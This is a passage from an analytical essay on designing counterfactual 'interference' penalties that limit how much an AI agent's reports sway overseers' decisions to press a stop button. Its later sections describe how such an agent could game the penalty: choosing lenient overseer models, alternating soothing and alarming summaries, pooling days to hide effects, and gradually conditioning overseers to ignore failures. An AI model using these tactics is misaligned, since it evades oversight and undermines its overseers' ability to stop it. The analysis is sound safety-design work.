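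Choosing a default report raises the same difficulty. The log and the summary lead to different decisions on the same days whichever is the default, but the agent is penalized only for departing from the default. If a company had always used reassuring summaries, an agent that switched to candid logs would be penalized for every press the logs caused. The designer therefore needs a reason to make the log the default, such as that it omits no failures. Silence isn't automatically a safer default, because overseers who hear nothing from the agent may turn to another source that also plays down failures.

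Some supporters of counterfactual analysis accept part of the criticism. Strzalecki reports that Mueller and Pearl (2023) want policymakers to set λ to 1 but would let individuals set it higher. Overseers who limit interference seem closer to individuals than to policymakers, since they are protecting their own decisions rather than allocating treatment to others.

### Two revolvers

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) argues that rules of this kind are incoherent. A player must choose between a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the result with each revolver is already settled, the two results are independent, and a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it. Switching to the safer revolver saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/42. The value of switching is 0.5 ×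 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule he should keep the more dangerous revolver.

This result depends on the independence assumption. If the safer revolver never killed a player who would have survived the other one, switching would be worth 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84 and would be the better choice under the rule.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose keeping the asymmetry but applying it to chances. Switching revolvers raises each player's chance of surviving from 5/6 to 6/7, so it is again worth 1/84. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails for people with a different genetic condition. Switching antidotes harms particular people because of something about them, whereas the spin of a revolver's cylinder has nothing to do with who the player is.

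Overseers can resemble either case. Whether someone happens to notice a line in a report is like a spin of the cylinder, while what an engineer already knows about the backup system is more like a genetic condition. The proposal would compare the overseers' chances of pressing after each report, given their state that day. Suppose their state settles what they do after the log, while the garbled summary leads them to press at random on 30 per cent of days. On the 30 per cent of days when they would press after the log, the summary lowers their chance of pressing from 1 to 0.3. On the other days it raises the chance from 0 to 0.3. The average size of the change is 0.42, the same as the reversed share under independence, but an auditor who hasn't recorded their state sees no change in the overall rate of pressing.

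### Is there a fact about what the overseers would have decided?

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects to the whole approach, arguing that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check the assumptions behind it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting what an action will do. In a 2020 talk, *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, he suggested renaming the statistical study of causality "assisted decision making". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he called Pearl's use of counterfactuals in personalised medicine "utterly meaningless".

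Like Dawid and Senn's argument about doctors, the argument from 2000 applies to an agent choosing a report, but not to an auditor asking what the overseers would have done on Tuesday. Calling the auditor's question "meaningless" is a stronger criticism than calling it "untestable", and it would be justified if there were no fact about what the overseers would have decided.

Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sorts theories of rational choice by how much of a hypothetical situation they treat as determinate. Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, assume that each available option would have had a definite outcome. Lewis assumes only that each outcome would have had a definite chance. Sobel and Joyce allow that even the chances may be indefinite. The first view implies that the overseers either would have pressed on Tuesday or would not have. On the second, we may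 be able to say only that they would have had, for instance, a 50 per cent chance of pressing.

Even if there is no definite outcome, an auditor should not conclude that the penalty is zero. Gallow describes a ticket that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. A theory that weights each outcome by the probability of the matching statement then values the ticket at zero, and wrongly implies that buying it is acceptable. In the same way, "they would have pressed" would have probability zero every day, so the agent would never appear to have averted anything.

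Using chances avoids this mistake but doesn't narrow the range of answers. A chance can be 0 or 1, so every admissible model in which the overseers' state settles their decisions is also a model of chances. The reversed share can still be anything from 0.10 to 0.90. But if the state of real overseers fixes only the chances of their decisions, "reversed" means that the two reports would have led to different decisions if chance had operated separately after each, and it no longer describes a definite event on a particular day.

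### Coherence and identifiability

Gelman and Mikhaeil's charge of incoherence relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that preferences based on counterfactual utilities satisfy these axioms if we apply the axioms to whole sets of potential outcomes. The violations arise when someone compares only the actual outcomes.

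For example, suppose lottery a pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery b pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery c pays 3, 5 or 7, with each lottery's payoffs equally likely. A person who wants the lottery she picks to beat the one she rejects will prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each time with a 5/9 chance of winning. She regards "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different options, so her preferences only appear to form a cycle. An interference penalty with a fixed overseer model avoids even the appearance of a cycle, because it compares every report with the same log.

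The paper also applies the revolver example's numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or demand cash bail. With bail, 86 per cent of arrestees are not rearrested before trial, compared with 83 per cent of those released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14 per cent of arrestees and causes the rearrest of 12 per cent. A judge who thinks harm caused by the state's coercion is worse than a failure to prevent crime could reasonably choose release. Strzalecki, the critic of Hippocratic utility, also co-wrote this defence. The two positions are compatible because a preference can be coherent and still depend on which drug came first.

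Gelman and Mikhaeil's use of chances has its own problem. We can write "survives with this revolver and dies with the other" as a comparison or as a product. The two agree when each outcome is either 0 or 1, but not when we use chances instead. The comparison then favours the safer revolver, while the product gives −1/21 again.

The same paper, citing a proof by Koch and Imai (2025), states that experiments determine a counterfactual utility's expected value in every case only if the utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. With two actions, an additive utility ranks policies exactly as some ordinary utility would, but with three or more, it can express preferences that no ordinary utility can.

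The reversal penalty isn't additive. For decisions of 0 or 1,

|H_0 − H_1| = H_0 + H_1 − 2 × H_0 × H_1

The first two terms average 0.50 and 0.40 on the interfered days, and the data determine both averages. The product averages q, the share of days on which the overseers would press after either report. The data do not determine q, so a designer who wants to penalise reversals must decide how to handle it.

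### A limit of 30 per cent

Suppose the designer forbids any conduct that reverses more than 30 per cent of decisions. The following table shows what different policies imply for the summary on the interfered days, before and after the auditor records the overseers' mood each morning. The verdicts and the assessment of the policies below are inferences from the running example, not results from the literature.

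| Policy | Figure used, mood not recorded | Permitted? | Figure used, mood recorded | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the monotone model | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |
| Fix the independent model | 0.50 | No | 0.22 | Yes |
| Average these two models equally | 0.30 | Just | 0.16 | Yes |
| Take the worst case | 0.90 | No | 0.25 | Yes |
| Use press rates only | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |

When the mood is recorded, the independent model assumes independence within each mood. All five rows then lead to the same verdict, so recording the mood settles a dispute that arguing about the right model could not. But the margin is small. The worst case exceeds 0.30 if the log would have led to presses on fewer than 80 of the 100 worried days, rather than the estimated 90, and an error of that size would not be surprising in a test of 1,000 days.

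Basing the penalty on the monotone model sacrifices little usefulness, because the agent is penalised only for the change in the press rate. But this penalty leaves out all reversals beyond that change, which could be as much as 80 per cent of decisions here. The independent model can count too many reversals. If the overseers press after half of all logs, it assigns a reversed share of 0.50 to every other report, including the same log in a new typeface. The agent could then avoid the penalty only by sending the original log, and would have no reason under the penalty to prefer a harmless change to a manipulative one.

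Averaging over models amounts to fixing a single model. The reversed share is 0.90 − 2q, so an equal average of the monotone and independent models gives the same result as one model with q = 0.30, and has the same drawbacks and blind spots. The verdict also depends on the weights. If the designer gives the independent model 51 per cent of the weight instead of 50, the reversed share rises from 0.30 to 0.304 and the rule forbids the summary. More data of the same kind cannot correct the weights.

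The worst-case policy never permits a report that reverses more than 30 per cent of decisions, as long as the press rates are accurate and the true model is among those the designer considers. It also sacrifices the most usefulness. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* warns that worst-case rules can be too conservative and may not recommend anything, especially with many options. Minimising regret, one of several alternatives Strzalecki lists, is less severe. Suppose each reversed decision counts as a loss of 1 and the summary's other advantages are worth g per day. A worst-case designer sends the summary only if g exceeds 0.90. A designer who minimises the largest possible regret compares 0.90 − g, the most she could regret sending it, with g − 0.10, the most she could regret withholding it. She sends it if g exceeds 0.50.

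When presses are rare, the limit itself allows serious interference. Suppose the overseers press after 20 per cent of logs, and a summary stops them from ever pressing. The summary reverses 20 per cent of decisions, so every policy permits it. A log in a new typeface that leaves the press rate at 20 per cent could reverse 40 per cent of decisions in the worst case, or 32 per cent under independence, so both of those policies forbid it. The designer can avoid permitting the summary by also limiting the share of would-be presses that a report averts. The summary averts all of them, which the designer can tell from the press rates alone.

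Penalising only press rates is the easiest policy to run and test. It doesn't penalise the agent for the new typeface, so it rarely obstructs useful changes. But it misses averted and provoked presses that cancel out. An agent could even create this cancellation by tossing a coin each day to choose between a soothing summary, which lowers the press rate from 0.50 to 0.30, and an alarming one, which raises it to 0.70. The overall rate would stay at 0.50. The designer can stop this by comparing each kind of report with the log separately, but that doesn't work if the same report has opposite effects on days that look alike.

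### If the agent chooses the model

An agent that picks its own overseer model to minimize the reversal penalty will choose the highest q that fits the data. That choice gives the lowest reversed share, which here equals the change in the press rate, so the reversal penalty becomes a rate penalty.

With more than two options, the most lenient model depends on what the designer penalises. In the earlier example with pressing, pausing and continuing, an agent free to choose a model for each penalty would use the one with the fewest changes under a reversal penalty. Under a case penalty, on a day when the overseers let it continue, it would switch to the ordered model, which implies that the log would not have led the overseers to press.

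This needn't involve deliberate deception. Suppose engineers train an agent to predict its overseers and to earn reward, and calculate the penalty from the agent's own overseer model. Training can then increase the reward by moving the model towards a coupling that gives a smaller penalty. The data won't correct this shift, because it doesn't make the predictions any worse.

The agent can exploit other policies in different ways. If the designer averages over a list of models with equal weights, the agent can add lenient ones. Ten slight variants of the monotone model and one independent model average about 0.14, well below the limit. Under the worst-case policy, adding models can't help the agent, but it can gain by persuading the designer that its summaries never provoke a press, since assuming monotonicity reduces the worst case from 0.90 to 0.10. A rate penalty doesn't require choosing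 a coupling, but the agent may still choose which days to pool. In the earlier case where the summary calmed worried overseers and alarmed calm ones, pooling the moods gives a change of 0.10, while comparing each mood separately gives an average change of 0.20.

The overseers should therefore choose the model, the assumptions and the groups themselves, before they know which reports their choice would permit. De Lara separates the tested part of a model from the chosen part, which would help because the overseers could keep the coupling in a component that training doesn't alter.

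This removes the agent's control over the model but not over its own conduct. If the agent knows that the overseers have fixed the monotone model, it can look for reports that change which days they press on without changing how often they press. The worst-case policy blocks that strategy. It also gives the agent a reason to help record facts such as the overseers' mood, because doing so narrows the range, and a narrower range permits more reports. But the range also narrows when overseers become predictable. An agent that spends months accustoming them to ignore failures, until they hardly ever press after either report, can reverse very few decisions, and it passes every test in the table.
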